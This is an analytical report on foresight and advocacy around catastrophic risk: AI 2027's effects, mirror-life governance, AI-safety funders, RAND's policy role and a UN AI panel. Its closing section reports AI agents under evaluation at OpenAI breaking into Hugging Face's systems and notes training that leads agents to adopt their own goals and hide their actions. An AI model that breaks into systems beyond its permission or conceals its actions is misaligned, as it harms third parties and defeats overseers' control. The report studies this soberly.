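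Critics of *AI 2027* fear that it could have a more dangerous effect by encouraging governments to speed up AI development. In its scenario, China is a few months behind the United States and will steal what it can't build, and whoever gets superintelligence first may dominate the world. An American official who believes this may well decide to go faster, and a Chinese official could draw the same conclusion. In Dafoe's account of AI races, the fear of losing makes rushing attractive, and a vivid story can increase that fear even if its author wants everyone to slow down.

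Kokotajlo and his co-authors state that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed for accuracy. They compare it to the American military's planning for a war over Taiwan, which doesn't imply a wish to fight one. They also note that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted AGI within five years, so the race depended little on their scenario.

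The comparison with war planning is only partly convincing, because armies keep most of their plans secret and AI 2027 was written to be read widely. The plot is a better defence. In the racing ending no country wins, because the AI serves neither the Americans nor the Chinese, and a reader who takes that seriously has a strong reason to want an agreement. Vance's answer suggests that readers can absorb both the warning and the fear of China, and that the fear may then decide what a government feels able to do.

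Since August 2026 the project has forecast only what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically possible. This largely avoids the circularity, because the forecast no longer depends on whether governments heed it. But it makes the forecast harder to prove wrong. If governments intervene and AI reaches the milestones late, the project can say that its condition wasn't met, and critics will have to work out how much of the delay the governments caused.

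## The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund

The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit founded in 2024, organises and pays for discussions of mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Companies already sell AI, but nobody has created mirror life, and the fund's staff hope nobody will. The first full public warning about it came in December 2024. By the end of 2025, several research funders had refused to pay for work towards it, and a UNESCO committee had recommended a worldwide moratorium.

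### Why mirror bacteria might be dangerous

Many molecules are chiral, meaning they come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be rotated to match the other. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would contain the opposite form of every chiral molecule in an ordinary bacterium. Evolution could not produce one because it works in small steps, and all these molecules would have to reverse at once.

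On its own, a mirror bacterium would function as well as the ordinary bacterium it copied. The danger comes from how other organisms would respond to it. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, compares biological molecules to hands and gloves, because a left glove won't fit a right hand. Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors shaped for molecules of the usual handedness, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. They also cut up an invader's proteins and show the pieces to other cells, which helps the body produce antibodies. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibody production.

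Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria might multiply instead. Outside the body, they would be safe from the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria, and probably from many of the microbes that eat them. Their main handicap would be that many nutrients have the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think there are enough of these, in the environment and inside animals, for mirror versions of common bacteria to grow.

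They conclude that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they do not estimate how likely this is.

Biologists are still far from being able to make a mirror bacterium. According to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), they cannot yet make mirror versions of the most complex structures in a cell, and they have not built even an ordinary cell from scratch. Estimates of the time needed usually run from 10 to 30 years. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* puts the cost at about half a billion dollars. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the 2024 warning, is more worried about the timing. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports his view that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work.

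### From a donor's files to a working group

Chemists at Purdue University had raised the problem in 1992, after another team made the first mirror-image protein. They wrote in *Science* that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life and that anyone hoping to make them should consider this first, but hardly anyone did so for almost thirty years.

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), an article in MIT Technology Review, describes how some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest bold projects to the National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria became a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," said John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organisation in California. No immunologists or specialists in infectious disease attended.

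The foundation gave $4 million to a team that included Adamala. One of the project's aims was to assess "the risks and rewards of mirror life", according to UC San Diego's *Researchers ‘Handed’ $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*. Chinese, German and European Union funders also supported mirror biology.

Open Philanthropy, the donor now called Coefficient Giving, had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. Someone on its biosecurity team suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began funding biosecurity research, including work on mirror life, by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT. Esvelt was already known for developing a way to spread genetic changes through wild populations and then urging caution about its use.

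Esvelt grew more worried as he read. In February 2022 he described the problem over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none, and neither did the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he consulted. Relman then worked with Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate in Chicago, and a group that included Adamala. From late 2023 they presented specialists with the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence and asked them to refute it.

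Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after considering the earlier stages of the immune response, when the body has to detect the invader. In early 2024 Relman and James Wagstaff, a structural biologist at Open Philanthropy, visited Glass and went through the arguments on both sides. "The more this went on, the more I started feeling ill," Glass told Ornes. Smith, the fund's current head, said in the presentation *Opening remarks* (2025) that Glass and Szostak became co-chairs of the working group.

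Unlike the organisers of a Delphi survey, the mirror-life group took one hypothesis from field to field, because each field had only part of the relevant knowledge. Chemists did not know how much progress biologists had made towards synthetic cells, biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become, and neither group had asked immunologists. The weakness of this method is that people who were worried about mirror life chose whom to ask. Readers also can't tell from a list of signatories how many specialists listened to the argument and remained unconvinced.

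Open Philanthropy's money probably mattered a lot, since the 1992 warning had led to almost nothing. The National Science Foundation's project might have uncovered the danger anyway, because assessing risks was part of its purpose. But that project was also funding work towards mirror cells, so a later discovery would have left less time to act.

### What the scientists recommended

The article in *Science* appeared in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors included two Nobel laureates, researchers from three institutions in China, and Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, who had led the 2019 project. Most had started out sceptical, and several had wanted to make mirror bacteria themselves. Their change of mind is stronger evidence than an ordinary signature because they were giving up research they had funding for.

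Adamala and colleagues' central recommendation was that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They recommended that research aimed at creating them not be permitted, and that funders say they won't support it. They also wanted steps to prevent the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested that governments consider monitoring purchases of some specialised materials.

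They asked for no new restrictions on most other work. Chemists could go on making mirror molecules for medicines, which may last longer in the body because its enzymes don't break them down easily. Most research on ordinary synthetic cells could continue too. They also proposed open, international research that would not require building an organism, on how to detect mirror bacteria and how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules.

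The article rejects the idea of making mirror bacteria safe by design. Biologists could make them depend on a substance not found in nature, much as the Foresight Guidelines had proposed for self-replicating machines. But evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and once a safe version existed, someone else could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

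Before publication, the group briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations, and the British and Singaporean governments, among others. It reached the Chinese government only indirectly. Glass said they were trying "to not blindside anybody".

### The fund's donors and meetings

Wagstaff left Open Philanthropy in 2024 to establish and lead the fund, and returned in January 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *James Wagstaff*. James Smith, one of the 38 authors, now runs the fund. Its donors include Coefficient Giving and Founders Pledge, an organisation through which entrepreneurs give to charity. The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* also records a grant for "scientist-led dialogues".

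The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* lists Smith and another author, Sebastian Oehm, among its key staff on the study, and says that neither the institute nor these staff received funding for it.

One donor therefore paid for Esvelt's early research, employed a scientist who helped to persuade Glass, and now helps to fund the organisation that convenes the discussion. Because of these ties, the fund's own events are not independent confirmation of the 2024 findings, although the ties have no bearing on whether an immune system would recognise a mirror bacterium.

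The first large meeting took place at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* reports that nearly 100 scientists and ethicists attended, and that many felt self-regulation was not enough. A technical workshop in Manchester that September covered technologies that might lead to mirror life. It coincided with a wider annual conference on synthetic life, which Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of ‘Mirror Life’* (2025) describes as bringing together scientists, engineers and policymakers.

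Later that month the US National Academies held a workshop, requested and supported by the fund, on the science, its benefits and risks, and how to govern it. The resulting volume, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), is a record of the proceedings, so it carries less weight than a committee's findings would.

Discussion also spread to other organisations' meetings. Participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference at Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) describes an October 2025 meeting of congressional staff, scientists, biosafety officers and ethicists at Arizona State University's centre in Washington.

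The fund and the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, planned a summit in Singapore for 2026. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* calls the summit the best near-term chance to build agreement on prohibiting the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that makes proteins in cells. This proposed ban went further than the *Science* article, which had not mentioned ribosomes.

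### Official responses

A German government advisory committee independently examined the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Several other bodies have made recommendations or changed their policies.

| Body | Response | Force |
|---|---|---|
| German Central Committee on Biological Safety | Supported the key findings in 2025 | Scientific advice |
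| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium | Advice to governments |
| UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse, October 2025 | Guidance, without a ban |
| Sloan Foundation, Renaissance Philanthropy and other private funders | Refused to fund work towards mirror organisms | Applies to their own grants |
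| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Called for clear "red lines", March 2026 | Advice to governments |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* distinguishes mirror molecules, which can be useful in medicine, from self-replicating mirror organisms, and argues that international guardrails should come well before anyone can make such organisms. The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* briefly explains the difference. According to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*, Chinese and American policy institutes issued a joint statement in 2026 that nobody should ever create mirror organisms. Their agreement is notable because their governments agree on so little, though the institutes can't commit either government.

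The funding refusals are the only firm restrictions among these responses, but a company, an army or a rich individual could ignore them. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reported that, as of February, there was still no moratorium on research aimed directly at mirror life. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, was disappointed because he thought a ban on that research alone should be uncontroversial.

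RAND, which now studies mirror life as well as AI, has used scenarios to test existing rules. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many scientists and officials at first thought self-regulation was enough, but that many experts disagreed after working through the scenarios. RAND's ideas include an international framework to separate research on molecules from research on organisms, and a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention.

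In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) was still explaining the basic concept so that later discussions of governance could start from the same facts. RAND paid for the guide, although Matthew Nicotra had also signed the *Science* article.

### Scientists who disagree

Some scientists think the danger is remote. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, says that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science" and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin doubts that anyone will create them soon or that they would do much harm. He ranked them at about "position 382 on my list" of threats to humanity, though he wants the subject studied further.

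A more specific objection is that glycans, the sugar chains on the surface of cells, already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, even on microbes that cause disease, and the immune system can recognise both. Reversed handedness therefore does not by itself make a molecule invisible to the immune system, but the body might still respond too weakly to a bacterium in which everything else was reversed as well. Hand is concerned that a failure of early detection would be very dangerous even if some later defences still worked.

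Researchers could settle part of this dispute through experiments on mirror molecules alone. Fady's institute has listed such experiments and offers grants for them. The institute's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but Ireland notes that the evidence on immunity is less certain. No safe experiment could show how mirror bacteria would spread through an ecosystem, so whenever critics call the worst case speculative, its proponents can reply that nobody has refuted it.

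Esvelt replies that the stakes make certainty unnecessary: "You just don't muck around with existential risk like that." Suppose, for example, that mirror bacteria would bring medical benefits worth $10 billion, and that a global outbreak would cost $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output. A ban that prevented the outbreak would be worthwhile if the chance of one exceeded 1 in 10,000. Most people who have read the 2024 analysis would probably put the chance higher, and $100 trillion is far too low if extinction is possible.

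Suppose mirror ribosomes are also worth $10 billion, but banning them would cut the chance of an outbreak by only a tenth. The ban would then be worthwhile only if the chance of an outbreak without it were at least 1 in 1,000. Someone could therefore consistently support a ban on the organism and oppose one on the ribosome, which is close to the position of some scientists who make mirror molecules. Ellington's joke also points to a limit on Esvelt's argument, because people can imagine many unlikely catastrophes that would do enormous harm, and governments can't ban everything that might lead to one.

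The main practical disagreement is over mirror ribosomes. Adamala thinks they are a natural place to set a limit, because getting from there to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu replies that mirror ribosomes could make useful medicines more efficiently than chemists can, and that they are still far from a living cell. He would prefer rules that covered the risks of unnatural molecules in general. Fady could accept the use of mirror ribosomes outside cells if nobody ever put one into a living or synthetic cell. That compromise would preserve most of the benefit, but someone would have to check that every laboratory kept to it.

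### Why agreement came faster than for AI

Eight years after the Puerto Rico meeting, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in AI development, but no leading laboratory stopped. By contrast, according to Adamala, within a year of the warning about mirror life, virtually everyone in the small community that wanted to make the cells had agreed not to.

The most obvious reason is that mirror bacteria have little to offer. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which gave countries a strategic advantage and which some people once hoped to use for digging. Mirror bacteria might make mirror molecules for drugs, but chemists can make those molecules in other ways. No company sells a product that depends on mirror bacteria, so a ban would not put anyone out of business. By contrast, AI companies were already selling their models when the pause letter came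 out, and every month of delay would have cost them money.

The known projects also relied largely on public grants of a few million dollars. Their leaders could move to related subjects, such as ordinary synthetic cells, without giving up their careers. An AI company that stopped developing stronger models would have to justify the decision to investors who had funded that work.

Nobody seems to be racing to make mirror life either. In Dafoe's account of AI, laboratories cut corners because winning the race is worth so much more than losing it. A country that made mirror bacteria first would gain an organism that might kill its own people and crops. That danger makes restraint easier for most governments, though it might not deter a terrorist group.

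The size of the request matters too. The *Science* article asked scientists not to do something that was still impossible and that few were attempting, and it left most of their current work alone. The pause letter asked companies to stop their main activity at once. The 2015 open letter on AI is a closer comparison. It asked only for more safety research, and company scientists signed it readily.

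It probably also helped that the scientists spent more than a year trying to refute the hypothesis and published a long report that other specialists could examine. But better evidence alone would not have removed the AI companies' reasons to continue, so the lack of money at stake in mirror biology probably mattered more.

Those conditions may not last. A working mirror ribosome could give drug companies a product to defend, which is one reason the fund's supporters want a prohibition before anyone builds one. Glass told Noema that he could imagine a future company promising to build mirror life that was "completely safe" because the company would keep the organisms contained.

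## Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund do little foresight themselves, but their decisions about which problems to fund help determine which foresight groups exist. They have supported many of the organisations that forecast AI's progress or study how to govern it. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund exists partly because a member of Coefficient Giving's staff suggested the subject.

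Coefficient Giving, which used the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has made more than $4 billion in grants since 2014, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI safety. That total includes large sums for global health and farm animal welfare. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly advises Jaan Tallinn and organised about $152 million in gifts from 2019 to 2025.

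### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Coefficient Giving chooses its fields by three criteria. A problem is important if it affects many individuals deeply, neglected if few others are paying to solve it, and tractable if a donor could plausibly make progress on it. Coefficient Giving has mostly applied the criteria as a matter of judgement, but other effective altruists turned them into a formula:

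good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar).

The three factors stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Suppose that solving either of two problems would do 1,000 units of good, and that a 1 per cent increase in spending on either would solve 0.1 per cent of it. The world spends $10 million a year on the first and $1 billion on the second. An extra $1 million increases spending on the first by 10 per cent, which solves 1 per cent of the problem and does 10 units of good. On the second problem, the same money does 0.1 units of good, a hundredth as much.

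The formula explains why these donors like obscure subjects, but its result depends on how a field is defined. In 2016 AI catastrophe looked extremely neglected if the field was "research on AI that escapes human control", and much less so if it was "research on the social effects of computers". A field may also be small because nobody can think of anything useful to do in it, and a donor who assumes ordinary tractability will overrate such a field.

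### The choice of AI

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's early work, published a long critique of the organisation now called MIRI in 2012 and declined to recommend it to donors. By August 2015, however, Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for the Future of Life Institute's first grants. In his May 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky made AI a major priority. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10 per cent and argued that very few donors were preparing for it.

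The choice has proved a good forecast, although it came from a small social circle. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works. The disclosure was commendably full, and it shows that Open Philanthropy's view of which AI projects were promising came partly from people running them.

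### A billion dollars in 2026

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes how quickly its spending has grown.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than double what it gave Epoch AI in the previous four years. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity as a result.

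A sixfold increase in spending makes the field less neglected, so by the formula an extra dollar should now do about a sixth as much good as in 2024 if nothing else has changed. But Coefficient Giving thinks present work has become more urgent because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. It also expects many new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money.

It has also simplified its approvals, so a typical grant now needs the active consent of only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Fast decisions suit a technology that changes every few months, but they leave fewer people able to object.

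Coefficient Giving also sees it as part of its job to help start organisations that ought to exist but don't, and it has launched a programme, Project Tailwind, to find founders. It had already helped start a governance research organisation in 2019, when it gave $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

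The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund" because it mostly organises applications and evaluations for donors who make the gifts themselves. It began in 2019 with about $2 million originally from Tallinn. In each round it recruits assessors, known as recommenders. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve recommenders, three of them anonymous, in the Main, Fairness and Freedom tracks.

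The recommenders use what the fund calls the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*, each recommender states how valuable extra money would be to each applicant, and may revise the figures after talking to the others. The values normally fall as an applicant receives more. Donors likewise state how much they value deferring to each recommender. A computer then simulates the recommenders taking turns giving the money away.

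Suppose that two recommenders, A and B, each control $300,000 and give it away in steps of $100,000. They score three applicants as follows.

| Recommender and applicant | First $100,000 | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: forecasting group | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| A: policy institute | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| A: training course | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B: forecasting group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: policy institute | 7 | 6 | 4 |
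| B: training course | 5 | 3 | 1 |

A first gives $100,000 to the forecasting group (scored 10), and B gives $100,000 to the policy institute (7). On their second turns, each repeats their first choice, with scores of 7 and 6. A then gives a third $100,000 to the forecasting group (4). B scores the first $100,000 for the training course (5) above a third for the policy institute (4), so B gives the last $100,000 to the course. The forecasting group ends up with $300,000, the policy institute with $200,000 and the course with $100,000.

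If the fund had averaged the two sets of scores and always funded the project with the highest average, the policy institute would have got $300,000 and the forecasting group $200,000. The S-Process gave more to the forecasting group because A was enthusiastic about it, even though B thought it worthless. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* confirms that the process deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

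This is nearly the opposite of the rule at Asilomar, where just over a tenth of the participants could block a principle. It suits a field in which good ideas often look strange at first. But one enthusiast can fund a project that all the others consider harmful, unless the donor, who makes the final decision, departs from the result.

The recommenders come from the field they assess. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were recommenders in 2025. That year, a research programme that received half its money through MIRI got $593,000. Andrew Critch, who established the fund with Tallinn's support, is the volunteer president of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The two donors gave the initiative $549,000 in 2026. Neither case shows that anyone judged their own application, but some recommenders are anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check for conflicts of interest.

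### Many groups, two donors

In 2025 Tallinn was the only donor in the main round, which distributed $34.92 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The fund expected the 2026 main round to distribute between $14 million and $28 million, but the total came to $63.64 million. Most of the increase came from Moskovitz joining as a donor. The grants in the fund's 2026 table add up to about $29 million from Moskovitz and $25 million from Tallinn, who also pledged up to $9 million in matching money.

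Tallinn supported all 115 grants in the table, and Moskovitz also supported 70 of them. The eleven recipients listed below work on governance, forecasting or scenarios.

| Group | Tallinn | Tallinn's matching pledge | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $1,305,000 | | |
| AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers | $112,000 | | $239,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $429,000 | $650,000 | $3,000 |
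| Epoch AI | $104,000 | | $542,000 |
| GovAI | $552,000 | $274,000 | |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $10,000 | | $465,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $149,000 | $206,000 | $1,246,000 |
| Sage Future, which runs AI Digest | $7,000 | | $291,000 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | $143,000 | $138,000 | |
| Technology Strategy Roleplay, which runs scenario games | $523,000 | | |
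| The Future Society | $42,000 | $150,000 | $277,000 |

Moskovitz gave to seven of the eleven organisations through this fund. GovAI is the eighth, because it also gets grants from Good Ventures, the foundation Moskovitz and Tuna set up. Both men are also donors to the Foresight Institute.

When several of these groups agree about AI, a legislator should therefore be cautious about treating their agreement as independent confirmation. They may agree because the evidence is good, or because the donors chose people who already thought alike. But the donors don't seem to demand agreement. Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose median expert expected AGI in 2050, while Tallinn funds the AI Futures Project, whose founder expected AI to replace programmers by 2028.

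Dependence on so few people is also a practical risk, because a group can lose most of its budget if one donor changes his mind. Coefficient Giving itself argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that a wider range of donors would make the field more resilient and allow more kinds of research.

### RAND and the executive order of 2023

The best-documented link between these donors and a government decision is RAND. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity, which RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion. Matheny had been the founding director of CSET and had then worked in President Biden's White House, where the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott had also worked.

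Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on their most powerful AI models and encouraged checks on orders for synthetic DNA. That December, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico (*Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order*) that RAND staff had helped draft the order and that several provisions matched what RAND had recommended. RAND confirmed that its staff had taken part.

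RAND defended itself by saying that officials had asked for its advice, which it exists to provide. Some employees were uneasy about the connection with effective altruism, and Matheny told them it would be irresponsible to ignore catastrophic risks that policy-makers were asking about. The grants were less than 5 per cent of RAND's yearly income, so RAND as a whole did not depend on them, though its new AI work depended on them much more.

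RAND's influence on the details of the order is therefore fairly well established, which is unusual for a private organisation. It is much less clear that the donor's money caused the order. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI policy, had also come from CSET and was already interested in the subject. Leading AI companies had already promised the White House in July to test their models, and GovAI's researchers had published similar proposals the same month. Without the grants, Biden would probably still have signed an order, perhaps with weaker reporting rules.

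The influence was also fragile. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its permanent reporting rule. Some of the order's ideas outlasted it, including the computing threshold that California adopted. The government's AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, with less emphasis on safety. Spending the same money on persuading Congress might have achieved something harder to undo, though Congress was passing very few laws on AI at the time.

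### Fellows in government

Donors also pay for people to work inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service started in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy. It recruits specialists in AI and biotechnology and pays many of them while they work for federal agencies, congressional committees or think tanks. Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) found Horizon fellows working at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, and for two of the committees most concerned with AI.

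The critics Bordelon cited feared that the programme was drawing Congress's attention to distant catastrophes and away from bias, privacy and copyright. They also pointed out that a licensing system for powerful models could protect OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies with ties to Open Philanthropy, from smaller rivals. Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and did not tell fellows what to work on, and Open Philanthropy said that it did not choose the fellows.

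Both replies may be accurate without fully answering the objection. A programme attracts people who already care about its subject, so it can change what an office pays attention to without instructing anyone. Still, congressional offices are short of technical staff and choose which fellows to accept. If Horizon closed, many offices would probably turn to company lobbyists for the same expertise.

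Companies also pay for fellows. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supported a group of AI fellows in senators' offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association said the companies had no part in selecting or placing them. That safeguard should be judged by the same standard whether the money comes from Microsoft or Moskovitz, and if it is inadequate, both programmes need stricter rules.

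In Britain, The Citizens, a campaigning journalism group, made a similar complaint after investigating the government's Frontier AI Taskforce. It warned in Byline Times (2023) that private interests might unduly influence the taskforce's members, some of whom were effective altruists. The taskforce became the AI Security Institute, which now tests leading models. The institute's record is probably better evidence of its independence than the beliefs of the taskforce's members in 2023.

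### The "doomer industrial complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the broader accusation that public distrust of AI was manufactured (Fortune, 2025). His main source was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had spent years mapping the organisations that warn about AI. She counted hundreds of groups in favour of strict regulation or a moratorium, and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange. She put their combined spending on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest donor.

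Open Philanthropy answered that AI could bring enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work on managing the risks. Its own figures broadly support Weiss-Blatt's account of where the money comes from. The total will probably rise by another billion in 2026 alone.

Sacks's conclusion doesn't follow from the map, though. To show that donors manufactured the distrust, he would need evidence that people exposed to their campaigns became more worried than people who weren't. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI. Many people worry about jobs, children or electricity bills, which are not these donors' main subjects. The New York Times reported the same month that Sacks himself still held hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI, although he and the White House denied any conflict of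 interest.

The argument intensified in 2026. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) describes how the Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting "doom", and how critics reply that the attacks distract from growing public concern.

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claimed in a report that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and that its members had pledged another $37.8 billion. The group also counted more than $611 million in gifts to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a commentary on the coverage, calls the New York Post's account of the report deceptive. The largest figures are a poor measure of spending on AI, because Coefficient Giving also funds malaria prevention and animal welfare. Even the $611 million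 combines election donations with research grants, which affect policy in different ways.

These donors also pay for journalism. Tallinn gave the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism $807,000 in 2026. The center plans to spend $10 million by the end of 2027 on AI coverage by mainstream and independent newsrooms (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Local and specialist newsrooms badly need such money. But a reporter whose salary comes from a donor to AI safety groups is in an awkward position when covering those groups, and readers should know who pays.

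### The UN scientific panel on AI

The General Assembly's 40-member scientific panel on AI, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. The brief covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and a permissive environment had occurred together in a real system. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide their actions.

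Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Tallinn and Moskovitz, who both invested early in Anthropic, fit that description of the donors, as does Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI its 2017 grant. One such tie had been public since June 2025, when Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit AI laboratory, with money from Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, among others.

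The UN says that the panel's members serve in a personal capacity and independently of any company. The UN (2026) called the panel's preliminary report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. The panel's named funders are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, so neither Tallinn nor Moskovitz is listed. Tech Policy Press points out that naming funders does not manage their influence. The preliminary report did not include funding amounts or declarations of members' interests. Tech Policy Press treats this as a gap in the panel's safeguards, not as evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

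The brief describes a serious failure at OpenAI and raises doubts about how the whole industry trains its agents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that donors bought the company a friendly review. A subtler version of the charge fits better, because donors who fear losing control of AI would welcome a UN document about that risk. But Hugging Face was hacked, and a panel with no such ties would also have had good reason to examine the case.

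The UN could have avoided much of this dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution, which did not set out how the panel would make its rules. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member states that sets their rules, including those on conflicts of interest. The AI panel needs experts, and many leading experts on AI safety have taken money from these donors. It would take little effort to publish every member's grants and shareholdings and to keep members out of sections that concern their own funders.

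### Donors with shares in AI companies

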